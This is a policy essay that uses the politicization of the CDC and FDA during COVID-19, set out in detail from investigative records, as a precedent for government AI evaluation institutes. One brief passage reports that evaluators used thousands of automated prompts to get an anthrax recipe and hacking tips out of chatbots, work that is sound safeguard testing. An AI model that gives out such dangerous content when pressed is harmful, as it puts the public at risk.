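# The politicization of public health agencies during COVID-19 as a precedent for AI safety bodies

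## Public health agencies, AI evaluation institutes and what politicization means

The COVID-19 pandemic, which began in early 2020, drew public health agencies in many countries into party politics. In the United States, the conflict focused on two federal agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks disease and issues advice, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines and vaccines companies may sell. Trust in the CDC fell, Democrats and Republicans came to rate it very differently, and many states cut the powers of their health officials.

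Since 2023 several governments have founded AI evaluation institutes, which test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Their findings, like those of health agencies, can embarrass a government or cost an industry money, and some people already fear that the institutes will be politicized too. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, two former officials said that the White House had asked the American institute's staff to report to it informally, and critics worried that someone might alter or mute the findings to suit the tech industry. Whether the pandemic is a good guide to that danger depends on what the institutes do and what people mean by "politicized".

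### The CDC and the FDA

Most of the CDC's work is collecting and sharing information. According to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)* (2025), the agency runs more than 100 surveillance systems, which track cases of disease and other health events over time. Much of the data comes from state and local health departments, usually under voluntary agreements. The CDC also manages laboratories that can identify new or unusual threats, develops test kits and sends them to public health laboratories around the country, and writes guidance for doctors, health departments and the general public. In fiscal 2023 it awarded 6,982 grants worth over $12.6 billion, with most of the money going to other governments.

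Little of the CDC's work involves giving orders. The Congressional Research Service describes it as "not primarily a regulatory agency". It does administer quarantine regulations for disease that crosses state or national borders, as well as rules on the medical examination of immigrants and on who may possess dangerous pathogens. During the pandemic it used its legal authorities "in new ways", according to the Congressional Research Service (2022), which gives the example of a moratorium on evictions.

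States hold most of the power to close businesses or require masks. The US Constitution gives the federal government only listed powers and leaves states the general power to protect health and safety, which lawyers call the police power. The Supreme Court relied on that power in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), when it upheld a fine for refusing smallpox vaccination. States pass part of it to counties and cities, and state law determines whether a governor, a health officer or a local board may issue an emergency order. Governors, mayors and county officials therefore issued most of the orders that closed restaurants in 2020. But many of these rules drew on CDC guidance, so a shopkeeper could easily blame the CDC for a rule it had no power to make.

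The FDA, by contrast, has binding authority. A company may not sell a new drug or vaccine in the United States until the agency has approved it or, for a vaccine, licensed it, based on trial results showing that it is safe and works. In an emergency, the FDA can act faster by issuing an emergency use authorization. Once the health secretary has declared that circumstances justify it, the agency may permit a product if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. "May be effective" is a much lower standard than proof, and it leaves the agency to judge how much evidence is enough. Given the same data, the agency might permit a product this week or request two more months of follow-up. That discretion is an obvious target for anyone who wants to influence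 the agency.

The president nominates the heads of both agencies and the Senate confirms them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the CDC Do?*, the president typically chose the CDC director without the Senate until 2022. Both agencies are part of the Department of Health and Human Services, under a cabinet secretary, and the law on the CDC director's post, *42 U.S.C. § 242c*, assigns its main functions to the secretary, "acting through the Director". Unlike the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, neither head has removal protection, a legal rule that allows dismissal only for stated causes. Congress steers the CDC through its funding, which it divided among more than 160 separate budget lines in fiscal 2024.

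Outside experts provide a partial check. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) votes on who should receive which vaccine, and the CDC director then decides whether to adopt its advice. A similar committee advises the FDA on whether the evidence for a vaccine is good enough. These votes do not bind the agencies, but the committees generally meet in public, so people can see when an agency head departs from their advice. Under federal law, ACIP's votes also determine which vaccines the government buys through its Vaccines for Children program, for which roughly half of American children are eligible. However, the health secretary appoints ACIP's members, so a politician can influence this check.

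### AI evaluation institutes

The best-resourced AI evaluation institute is probably Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The OECD describes it as the first government-backed AI safety body and the model for others in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The American one, here called the US center, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has had three names since 2023 (AISI, CAISI and, from autumn 2026, CAISSI).

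An evaluation starts when a developer agrees to hand over a model, often before its public release. Developers frequently give the US center versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators want to know both what the model can do and how well its safeguards stop users from getting it to do so. With its safeguards in place, a model may refuse every question about explosives even if it could answer them in detail.

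Evaluators measure capability by setting tasks of known difficulty. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI has tested models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Evaluators measure safeguards by trying to break them. The same article describes four experts who asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

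The findings can go to the developer, the government or the public. UK AISI tells the company about the weaknesses it finds, and the company tries to repair them and reports back. It also briefs ministers. In November 2026 it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them, though it remained "highly uncertain", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee and asked the institute to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The public was able to read the letter because of his request. Much other work stays private. The US center has published some assessments, including one of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro that NIST lists on its website,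 but by November 2026 it had stopped releasing its research.

These institutes usually cannot block a release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no regulatory power, and according to The New York Times, its researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models. The institute itself claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. The two accounts may be describing different things, but in either case the access depends on the companies' goodwill. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to a model, and rules out mandatory licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports on a November 2026 bill that would require developers to submit certain models to the National Security Agency. Developers could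 generally deploy them only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. This would be much closer to the FDA's licensing, though the power would go to an intelligence agency and not to the US center.

Their legal basis is also weak. The US center had no permanent legal standing as of May 2026, and bills to give it one had not passed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In Britain, the prime minister moved UK AISI from the science department to the Cabinet Office as part of a general reorganization, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. The CDC also began by executive action, in 1946, and still has no single law that defines its mission and structure.

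According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US center is responsible for both measuring dangerous capabilities and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A body with both jobs will find it harder to persuade outsiders that its advocacy never affects its measurements.

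### Three senses of politicization

People who complain that an agency has become political can mean nearly opposite things. Ali Mokdad and Christopher Murray, two professors of health metrics, argued in Think Global Health's *The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Needs to Be Reformed* that the Trump administration sidelined the CDC and that under Biden the agency furthered the president's agenda. They wanted it to be independent of the government. Paragon Health Institute, in its advocacy paper *Unauthorized & Unprepared*, also calls for a less political CDC, but it objects that the agency widened its own mission and passed off inconclusive data as scientific fact. It wants Congress to define the agency's role and cut it back, which would give elected politicians more control over the agency.

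It helps, then, to use politicization as an umbrella term and to keep apart three things under it: political control, partisan attack and overreach.

Political control means that elected leaders or their appointees change, delay or suppress an agency's technical work. For example, a health agency's scientists might expect a new variant to fill the hospitals within six weeks, and a minister's aide might hold back the estimate until after an election. If the minister published the estimate and then declined to close anything, the decision might be unwise, but it would not be political control. Elected leaders are entitled to reject advice, but tampering with the facts is a problem because other people need them to judge those leaders.

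Partisan attack means that politicians or campaigns treat an agency as an opponent, so that their supporters judge it along party lines. For example, a candidate who has never disputed any of the agency's figures might tell a rally that it works for the other side, and his voters might then stop believing its hospital counts. Ordinary criticism is about the agency's work. A legislator who shows that a test kit failed, and asks why, gives people of any party a reason to think less of the agency.

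An agency overreaches when it acts beyond its legal powers or when it presents a choice between values as if the evidence alone settled it. Suppose a health director announces that "the science" requires schools to stay closed. She has evidence about how many infections closure would prevent and rougher evidence about how much learning children would lose, but no study can establish how many infections a lost term of school is worth. She may well be right to favor closure, but a parent who weighs the two differently has not made a scientific mistake. If she tells him he has, he may come to distrust the infection figures as well.

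Any of these can occur alone. An aide can bury a report without any campaign mentioning it, a candidate can denounce an agency that has done its job properly, and an agency can overreach under a popular government without anyone objecting. But they can also lead to one another. The director's announcement about schools gives the candidate a fair complaint to mix in with unfair ones. If he wins, he has a reason to put his own people in charge of the agency's reports, and once the other party learns of that, its voters start to doubt the reports too. Scientists under attack may also be tempted to overreach by sounding more certain than they are.

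The remedies also conflict. Legal independence makes an agency harder for politicians to control, but it leaves fewer people able to correct the agency if it overreaches. A narrow mandate limits overreach but gives politicians a way to influence the agency. Neither remedy does much to stop a candidate from attacking it.

### Arguing from a precedent

Anyone who treats the pandemic as a precedent for AI evaluation institutes has to show more than a resemblance. They have to identify a mechanism in the pandemic, meaning a chain of causes that led from some act to some harm, and show that the conditions for it also hold for the institutes. Viruses and software differ in many ways, but a difference weakens the argument only if it removes one of those conditions.

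One possible mechanism is that health advice imposed daily burdens on the whole population, people disagreed about whether those burdens were worth bearing, and politicians could therefore win votes by attacking the adviser. This requires advice that ordinary people have to live with. AI evaluation institutes mostly advise companies and ministers, so the mechanism would not currently apply to them, although it might if evaluations began to take popular products off the market. Another possible mechanism is that appointees hold back an awkward finding. This requires only an agency that answers to politicians and has no firm right to publish, and on present evidence that condition looks easier to meet in the AI case than at the CDC.

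Showing that a mechanism operated takes several kinds of evidence. Investigators can use emails to prove that an official rewrote a report, but not to find out whether anyone trusted the agency less as a result. Pollsters can date a fall in trust and identify which party's voters account for it, but they usually can't isolate the cause. Researchers can isolate a cause in an experiment by showing different messages to randomly chosen people, though the setting is artificial. Comparisons between countries help identify the conditions under which the mechanism operates, since they show whether agencies with more legal independence fared better.

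Even a well-supported mechanism shows only that a technical body can lose its credibility in a particular way. The pandemic agencies provide little evidence of how often this happens, since people study them partly because things went so badly.

The two kinds of body also differ in scale. The CDC has roughly 13,000 staff, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, while the US center has a budget of about $10 million a year. UK AISI had £66 million a year in mid-2026, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a further £120 million in October. The table compares the two kinds of body.

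| | CDC and FDA | AI evaluation institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | FDA: detailed statutes. CDC: many separate provisions and no single founding law | Mostly administrative decisions; the US center had no permanent legal standing as of May 2026 |
| Powers | FDA: can refuse permission to sell. CDC: mainly advice, data and grants, with some quarantine powers | Testing by agreement with developers; usually no power to block a release |
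| Size | CDC: about 13,000 staff and $17.3 billion in fiscal 2024 | UK AISI: over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in mid-2026. US center: about $10 million a year |
| Who is regulated | FDA: makers of drugs, vaccines and other products. CDC: few people directly, though states and localities turn its advice into rules for everyone | Nobody; a small number of AI developers take part voluntarily |
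| Who sees the findings | The public sees much of the data, the guidance and the advisory votes | Developers and governments; the public sees a part |

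## Documents and investigations: how the CDC and FDA became partisan targets

Most of what outsiders know about the CDC and FDA in 2020 comes from internal emails and interviews with officials. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained hundreds of CDC emails and other records and published its account that October. The Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis later reviewed more than 200,000 pages of documents and interviewed 19 senior officials, including Robert Redfield, whom President Trump had appointed CDC director. Such records are good evidence of who changed a document and when, but weaker evidence of why, and the politicians who ran the inquiries also had their own motives.

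### The CDC in 2020

The CDC's first serious failure of the pandemic was technical. By mid-January 2020 it had nearly finished designing a test for the virus, which it then had to supply to state and local laboratories. Each kit contained ingredients that stick to the virus's genetic material and a lab-made stand-in for the virus, used to check that the test worked. Making both in the same place is risky because traces of the stand-in can contaminate the ingredients and make plain water test positive. According to ProPublica, the scientist in charge took the risk because hiring a company for part of the work would have added at least ten days. On February 3, one batch failed this way. He set it aside but released another that had passed through the same laboratories, and state laboratories soon reported the same fault.

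The CDC took about three weeks to start sending replacements. The FDA had not yet authorized any commercial test, so very few laboratories could test for the virus as it spread. Lawyers at the health department blamed contamination in the scientist's laboratory, he blamed another CDC facility, and some of his colleagues suspected the test's design. None of them blamed a politician, and the episode fits none of the three senses of politicization, but the agency lost support in the White House because of it. Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, was already frustrated that the CDC had learned so little from its counterpart in Beijing, and he lobbied for Deborah Birx, a critic of the agency, to coordinate the federal response.

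On February 25 Nancy Messonnier, who ran the CDC's center for immunization and respiratory diseases, told reporters that she expected the virus to spread in the United States and that disruption to everyday life might be severe. Stock prices fell, and Trump was angry. That afternoon the health secretary, Alex Azar, said at a second briefing that the disease was contained. The next day the CDC identified the first American infection with no link to travel.

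Also on February 26, Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the White House coronavirus task force, and Pence's chief of staff told government press officers that his office had to approve major media requests about the virus. The CDC had held 17 telephone briefings for reporters in January and February. According to ProPublica, it held a few more, then stopped until June 12. Nobody seems to have banned the briefings, but Redfield told the subcommittee that for a while the White House approved none of the CDC's requests. Anne Schuchat, the agency's most senior career scientist, said that staff eventually gave up asking.

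A government may choose its own spokesman, so the change should be judged by whether the public still got the information. In early April the CDC wanted to tell reporters that infected children could die and that it now recommended cloth masks. An aide to Pence refused permission, saying the task force was already holding press conferences. Kate Galatas, a CDC communications official, could not remember the task force covering those topics in the same depth. If she is right, this was political control, because officials delayed technical findings that had no other reliable way to reach the public.

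In April White House officials objected to the CDC's draft advice on worship, including its comments on communion. When the agency released its other reopening guidance on May 14, it had instructions to leave worship out. On May 22 Trump announced that the CDC was issuing guidance for churches at his direction, and the agency posted a version without some of the White House's edits, which Redfield later called a mistake. The next day, according to ProPublica, the vice president's office called to say the edits were not optional, and CDC staff replaced the text. The new version left out face coverings, virtual services and advice to limit choirs, although the CDC's journal had recently described a choir practice after which 52 of 61 singers developed COVID-19. Jay Butler, who led the agency's response, wrote to colleagues that people would "get sick and perhaps die" as a result.

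The president was entitled to an opinion on how far to burden worship for safety, because that is a choice between values. He could have published his own advice under the White House's name. His aides instead put it on the CDC's website, which led congregations to believe that the agency's scientists saw no need to warn them about singing. This is the clearest case of political control in the record, because both versions survive and Butler compared them line by line.

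In August the administration went further and changed the advice on testing. CDC guidance issued on August 24 no longer recommended a test for everyone who had been in close contact with an infected person. Redfield told the subcommittee that "significant people" had wanted fewer such tests since Scott Atlas became a presidential adviser in late July. The most damaging evidence of motive is an email in which Birx wrote that Atlas thought finding cases was "bad for the President's reelection", though she was an opponent summarizing his opinion. The task force had also approved a draft of the guidance, but Brett Giroir, who oversaw testing, said the draft told contacts to isolate for 14 days, and he was surprised that the published version omitted this. The CDC restored the old recommendation on September 18, after weeks of criticism from public health experts.

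According to the subcommittee, appointees at the health department also tried to alter or block at least 19 of the CDC's scientific reports, and succeeded in altering or delaying at least five. One of the delayed documents was an alert to doctors about a potentially fatal inflammatory syndrome in children. An angry email from an appointee is evidence only of an attempt, because CDC staff sometimes ignored such emails. When Paul Alexander, an adviser in the department's press office, wanted to make a statement on the first 100,000 deaths "more positive", the agency did not use his changes.

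Political control could also mean making the CDC do more than its scientists thought justified. In March 2020 the agency issued an order, known as Title 42, under which border officers expelled people seeking asylum. Martin Cetron, who ran the agency's quarantine division, said his team had not drafted the order and could not find data to support it. He declined to work on it, and CDC director Robert Redfield signed it.

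Most of this happened out of public view, and the open attacks came later in the year. On July 8 Trump tweeted that he disagreed with the CDC's "very tough & expensive guidelines" for schools. That was a disagreement about policy, but two later attacks were partisan. In August he accused the FDA of being part of the "deep state", and in September Michael Caputo, a political ally he had put in charge of the health department's communications, accused government scientists of "sedition" in an online video.

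### The FDA in 2020

The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some COVID-19 patients in late March 2020. Trump had already said it could be a "game changer", citing a French study of 36 patients. Local 10's *Panel details pressure campaign for unproven COVID treatment* (2022) describes the evidence behind the authorization as small studies. In a letter to Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner when the drug was authorized, the subcommittee's chairman, Clyburn (2021), wrote that just after the decision a senior agency official had warned Hahn directly about the questionable science and the health risks.

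It is hard to say whether the FDA's March 2020 authorization of hydroxychloroquine was a result of political control. The "may be effective" standard is low, and doctors had nothing else to offer at the time. The FDA's later conduct is easier to judge. It revoked the authorization on June 15, once better evidence showed that the drug did not work and might be dangerous. Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, then tried to have it reinstated. According to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a volunteer in his office drafted a new request and passed it to a Michigan hospital system, which submitted it without mentioning the White House. The FDA refused. A sympathetic senator reported that everyone in the administration except Trump, Navarro and the chief of staff was avoiding the drug.

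The FDA did worse with convalescent plasma, blood plasma from people who have recovered. In August 2020, scientists at the National Institutes of Health thought the evidence was too weak to authorize it. Trump accused the FDA of stalling, and on August 22 Hahn called him to say a decision was close or already made. The authorization came the next day, on the eve of the Republican National Convention. At the White House press conference, Hahn said plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients. He had confused a relative reduction with an absolute one. If 10 patients in 100 would otherwise die and a treatment cuts deaths by 35 percent, it saves three or four of them. He soon apologized in public, without asking the administration's permission.

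The timing suggests political pressure, but it does not prove that the FDA would have refused the authorization without that pressure. Hahn exaggerated the evidence in the direction the president wanted, perhaps out of haste or a wish to please. Either way, people who heard the correction had some reason to doubt what he later told them about vaccines.

The FDA got its way on the vaccine guidance that followed. In September it proposed that manufacturers follow at least half their trial participants for two months after the last dose before applying for authorization, which would make authorization before the November election impossible. Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, and others objected, and the guidance sat at the White House for weeks. Trump called it "a political move". Hahn argued that any change would leak and make people less willing to trust a vaccine.

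On October 6 the FDA released briefing materials for its outside vaccine advisers and put the two-month standard in an appendix. Hahn informed the White House but did not ask for approval. Later that day Meadows told him that the formal guidance could go ahead. The White House's attempt at political control had failed, though Trump was right that the two-month standard had electoral consequences. The FDA had another way to publish the standard because it had to prepare for a public committee meeting and companies needed an answer. By contrast, Redfield said that the CDC usually could not issue guidance until the White House budget office approved it.

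### Schools, masks and boosters, 2021 and 2022

President Biden took office in January 2021 promising to let scientists speak. On February 12 the CDC issued new guidance on reopening schools, and its new director, Rochelle Walensky, said the guidance was free of political meddling. In May the New York Post reported on emails that a conservative group had obtained through a records request. The emails showed that the American Federation of Teachers, a large union that had supported Biden, had commented on a draft. The CDC had adopted the union's suggested language almost word for word in at least two places, including a passage saying that a new variant might require an update and another on alternative work for teachers at high risk. A career CDC official later told Republican investigators that sharing a draft this way was uncommon. The agency replied that it had consulted many organizations,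 and the union's president, Randi Weingarten, testified that the union had wanted schools open safely.

Consulting teachers about schools is sensible, and neither passage altered a scientific finding, but the CDC overreached by issuing terms on working conditions as scientific advice without disclosing who had suggested them. Unions and school districts bargain over working conditions, and parents who wanted schools open had a legitimate interest in that bargain. The Trump administration had a similar problem with industry. In April 2020, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, administration officials worked with Smithfield Foods executives to weaken the CDC's recommendations for a meatpacking plant with a large outbreak.

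The advice on masks changed several times. In February 2020 federal officials told healthy people not to wear them, and the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, said masks would not protect the public but health workers needed them. On April 3 the CDC recommended cloth masks for everyone, and Trump said as he announced the policy that he probably would not wear one. In May 2021 the agency told vaccinated people they could stop wearing masks in most places. In July, as the Delta variant spread, it asked them to wear masks indoors again wherever transmission was high, but it did not publish a key study behind the decision until three days later. Some Republicans in Congress alleged that the July change was political.

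Changing advice when a virus changes is not overreach, but the early advice on masks is harder to defend. Officials wanted to save scarce masks for hospitals, which was reasonable, but some of them justified this by saying that masks did not work. When they later recommended masks, skeptics could fairly ask which of the two statements was based on evidence.

On August 18, 2021, the Biden administration announced that it would offer booster shots to all adults from the week of September 20, before either the FDA or ACIP, the CDC's outside vaccine advisers, had ruled on them. The plan was conditional on their review, and the heads of the FDA and CDC had signed the announcement, but setting a public date made it awkward to say no. Two weeks later the FDA said that its two most senior vaccine reviewers, Marion Gruber and Philip Krause, would leave that autumn. Neither gave the boosters as a reason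 at the time, though press reports linked their departures to the plan. In September both helped write an article in *The Lancet* arguing that the general population did not yet need boosters.

The FDA's advisers voted 16 to 2 against boosters for everyone aged 16 and over, then unanimously in favor of them for people over 65 or at high risk. The agency authorized boosters for those groups and for people whose jobs exposed them to the virus. ACIP voted against including the last group, and Walensky overruled it. In November the FDA extended boosters to all adults. The White House put political pressure on a technical decision, and the outside advisers limited its effect for two months.

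### What the inquiries looked for

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the nonpartisan auditor that works for Congress, conducted the narrowest of three official inquiries. Its report *Scientific Integrity* (2022) examined how four health agencies handled complaints of political interference. None of the agencies had procedures that defined such interference or told staff how to report it. The agencies knew of no formal internal complaints between 2010 and 2021. But GAO interviewed 16 employees and opened a confidential hotline, and people at three agencies said they had seen what they believed was interference but had not reported it. Some feared retaliation, some did not know whom to tell, and others assumed their leaders already knew. Officials at the National Institutes of Health said they had no procedure because they had experienced no interference, but one of their employees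 described an instance to GAO.

GAO did not verify these accounts or decide whether interference had occurred, so its findings cannot settle who was to blame. They do show that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that no interference occurred. According to GAO, the health department accepted all seven recommendations and by 2025 had carried out three, all of which concerned written procedures. Training remained optional, and by March 2025 only 131 CDC employees, about one in a hundred, had taken it. An expert panel GAO later convened considered influence improper when it distorts or misuses the science behind a decision, which is close to the definition of political control used here.

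Drawing on documents and named witnesses, the Democratic-led Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that the Trump administration had systematically tried to bend the CDC and FDA to the president's interests. It published a list of 61 alleged instances of political interference on October 30, 2020, four days before the election, according to its *The Trump Administration's Pattern of Political Interference in the Nation's Coronavirus Response* (2021). The main findings of its October 2022 report on the CDC omit the agency's faulty test. They also stop at the end of the Trump administration, although the arguments over the teachers' union, the July mask guidance and boosters had all taken place before the report came out.

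After Republicans won the House in 2022, they gave a successor, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, a broader task that included investigating the origin of the virus. Its final report of more than 500 pages, *After Action Review of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, came out in December 2024 and concluded that the virus probably came from a laboratory accident in China. The report criticized the CDC for letting the teachers' union influence its guidance, and the FDA for rushing full approval of Pfizer's vaccine so that Biden could require vaccination. It praised Trump's travel restrictions and vaccine program, and gave little space to the edits and delays of 2020. Democrats on the panel published a dissenting account.

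The two subcommittees' starting points strongly influenced how they judged social distancing. In May 2020 the White House budget office urged the CDC to replace "six feet" with something vaguer in its restaurant guidance. The Democratic-led inquiry cites this as interference with science. The Republican-led one called the six-foot rule arbitrary, partly because Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, had testified that it "sort of just appeared". Both may be right, since the CDC had thin evidence for that exact distance and the budget office, whose stated worry was harm to business, had no better evidence for a different one.

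### Interference or the agencies' own mistakes

Many Democrats and public health officials think that politicians turned the agencies into partisan targets by taking control of their public statements and then attacking them. They can cite emails from the time and testimony from Trump appointees. Redfield agreed that the CDC's guidance "was compromised" on a couple of occasions. The health department denied interference in 2020 and told ProPublica that science and data had driven its decisions. A stronger reply is that the investigators counted failed attempts along with successful ones, and that some officials had practical reasons for bypassing the CDC. For instance, Birx wanted faster and more complete hospital data than the CDC was collecting, and in July 2020 the department told hospitals to report elsewhere. But a CDC analysis in May had found that ventilator figures were missing for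 57 percent of hospitals using the new contractor's system, compared with 6 percent of those using the CDC's system.

Many Republicans instead blame the agencies' loss of standing on error and overreach. The faulty test, the first advice on masks and the school guidance all support this explanation. So does Walensky's statement in August 2022, when she ordered a reorganization of the CDC, that its performance had not reliably met expectations. A court also ended the agency's moratorium on evictions. Defenders of the CDC reply that it was dealing with a new virus and that anyone's advice would have changed. This answers the complaint about changing advice fairly well, but it does not excuse officials who sounded certain when they were not.

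The CDC's test failed in early February 2020, before the White House took over the agency's communications, so interference cannot explain the failure. The failure may have made some aides more willing to push the agency aside, but the immediate trigger for the takeover was Messonnier's warning, which was accurate. When Trump visited the CDC on March 6, the test's problems were well known, yet he called the tests "perfect". If he had mainly been reacting to the agency's mistakes, he would probably have complained about the test and welcomed the warning.

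The school guidance, the mask reversals of 2021 and the booster dispute could not have caused the main interference or the first open attacks, because they came later. They may still have deepened existing distrust or given people better reasons for it. The early advice against masks is an exception, since it came before nearly everything else. The sequence makes interference the more likely explanation for how the conflict began in 2020, though overreach may be part of why it lasted.

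During the 2009 flu pandemic, the CDC wanted to recommend closing some schools for a week or two. According to the agency's acting director at the time, Barack Obama's chief of staff began rewriting the advice himself, but threw the paper away after another adviser said this was a bad idea. The CDC had no more legal protection then than in 2020, and relied on that adviser's sense of what was proper.

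Florida officials disagreed about who had damaged the standing of public health agencies. Waldman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating distrust and competing priorities during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analyzed interviews from 2021 and 2022 with 27 people in the state. Thirteen worked for the state health department, four were current or former legislators, and the others came from emergency management, universities and business. One legislator said that the public health community had "really hurt itself" by being too cautious for too long. Another said that Republicans had set out to discredit the CDC, and that existing hostility had worsened during the pandemic. A state health official recalled that the governor promoted vaccines at events around the state but stopped when Biden began promoting them in March 2021.

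An emergency management leader combined the two explanations, saying that when the CDC changed its advice on masks, people who already doubted masks took the change as proof. On this view, an ordinary revision did damage because people were already suspicious, and it then made them more suspicious. We cannot tell from the interviews how common this was, because only four of the 27 people interviewed were legislators and all 27 were describing what they believed had happened to other people's trust. Still, the interviews suggest that neither explanation is just a slogan from Washington, since people who disagreed about the facts of the response recognized both.

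### What case records cannot show

None of these records measures how much each episode changed public opinion. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis claimed that the administration had "fundamentally undermined" trust in public health, but its summary supports this only with the opinion of a CDC official, Cetron. Many of the emails became public months or years later, so a White House edit revealed in October 2020 or in 2022 cannot explain why anyone lost trust in April 2020. At the time, people could see that the CDC was silent and that the president contradicted its advice on masks.

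Claims about behavior are also hard to verify. Birx had the figures when she said that testing fell sharply after the August guidance and that the guidance was responsible. But people may also have sought fewer tests for other reasons, and an email is not enough to separate the causes. Schuchat believed that fewer Americans would have died if the CDC had been free to speak in the spring. She may well be right, but nobody can know what would have happened if the briefings had continued.

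The records are also uneven. Investigators with subpoenas looked mainly for the other party's misconduct, and officials who expected trouble wrote less down. The CDC's chief of staff warned colleagues in 2020 that political appointees could read their email. A Democratic-led committee never examined the booster decision as closely as it did the guidance for churches, so the list of incidents under Trump is longer partly because investigators searched more thoroughly there. This difference in scrutiny does not make the two administrations equivalent. No document from 2021 or 2022 published so far shows the White House replacing the CDC's text overnight against the written objection of the scientist in charge.

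## Personnel records: threats, resignations and dismissals

In 2020 strangers threatened county health officers over their pandemic advice, and by January 2021 more than 200 state and local health officials had left their posts. In 2025 a new health secretary dismissed all of the CDC's outside vaccine advisers, and the agency's director lost her job two months later.

### Harassment and departures, 2020 and 2021

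Ward, Stone and colleagues, in *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (2022), counted harassment and departures using a survey and news reports. The national association of local health departments surveyed all 2,430 departments between October 2020 and February 2021, and 583 replied. Of those, 335 (57 percent) reported some harassment since March 2020. Leaders mostly faced hostile comments on social media, but 88 departments reported direct threats to the safety of an individual or their family.

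Respondents to the survey ticked boxes for the kind of harassment and its target, so the total of 1,499 reports is not a count of incidents. A director who received fifty threats counted the same as one who received a single threat. Three departments in four did not reply, and those with threats to report may have been more likely to reply, which would make the 57 percent figure too high. But replies were scarcest from the West, where 40 percent of the local cases in the news had occurred, so the figure could also be too low.

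More than 26,000 public health workers answered a CDC survey in April 2021. *US Adults’ Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials* reports that about 23 percent of them had felt bullied, threatened or harassed because of their jobs, as had about 40 percent of leaders in other surveys. *Workplace Violence and the Mental Health of Public Health Workers During COVID-19* (2022) describes the CDC's respondents as a convenience sample, meaning they were not chosen at random. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but harassment was clearly common.

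It is hard to say how many officials left because of harassment. Starting from a list that journalists had compiled, Ward and colleagues found 222 officials who left state and local departments between March 2020 and January 2021. Of these, 120 resigned, 58 retired, 20 lost their jobs and 24 left in other ways. Reports of harassment accompanied 80 of the departures, or 36 percent.

That 36 percent does not measure how many departures harassment caused. In the survey, 43 percent of departments reported harassment of their leaders, so the officials who left do not appear to have been harassed more than the rest. The comparison is rough, because newspapers miss some harassment that a questionnaire picks up. But of the 30 officials whom the press described as receiving direct threats, only 10 left. Some of the retirements would have happened anyway. In the same survey, 25 departments said that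 32 leaders had resigned, moved to other duties or lost their jobs because of political pressure or conflict. This is better evidence of cause, though it depends on the judgment of whoever filled in the form.

In *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*, Glenn, Keogh and Aldridge (2026) analyzed 50 newspaper articles from 2020 to 2023 and found 87 incidents and 28 resignations. They warn that these counts do not measure how common harassment was. One article concerned Tamalee St. James Robinson, a health officer in Montana. A man she had never met asked the sheriff to supply weapons for a duel with her. She later resigned. The newspaper blamed hostile posts, hate mail, protests and the workload of the pandemic, but nobody can determine how much each contributed to her decision.

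Glenn and colleagues also count criticism and firing by elected officials as harassment, and they record 11 firings. These are better counted separately from threats by strangers, because a health official can ignore a threat but not a dismissal. Michelle Fiscus, who ran Tennessee's vaccine program, sued the state after losing her job and said it had fired her for promoting vaccination to adolescents. If she is right, the state used a dismissal to change what its health department told the public.

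The worst violence came after the emergency had ended, when a gunman fired at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta on August 8, 2025, and killed a police officer, David Rose. State investigators said the gunman had written about his discontent with COVID-19 vaccines. Hundreds of current and former health department employees then signed a letter accusing the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., of encouraging hostility toward them by spreading false claims. The department accused its critics of politicizing a tragedy. The gunman's writings are good evidence that he chose the CDC because of vaccines, but they do not show that any particular politician influenced him.

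### Dismissals at the CDC

Kennedy had spent two decades casting doubt on vaccines before he took office in February 2025. He and the White House could dismiss the CDC's director and advisers, appoint others and withhold the agency's findings without changing the law. Kennedy replaced people, whereas Trump's appointees in 2020 had mostly edited the work of people who stayed in their jobs.

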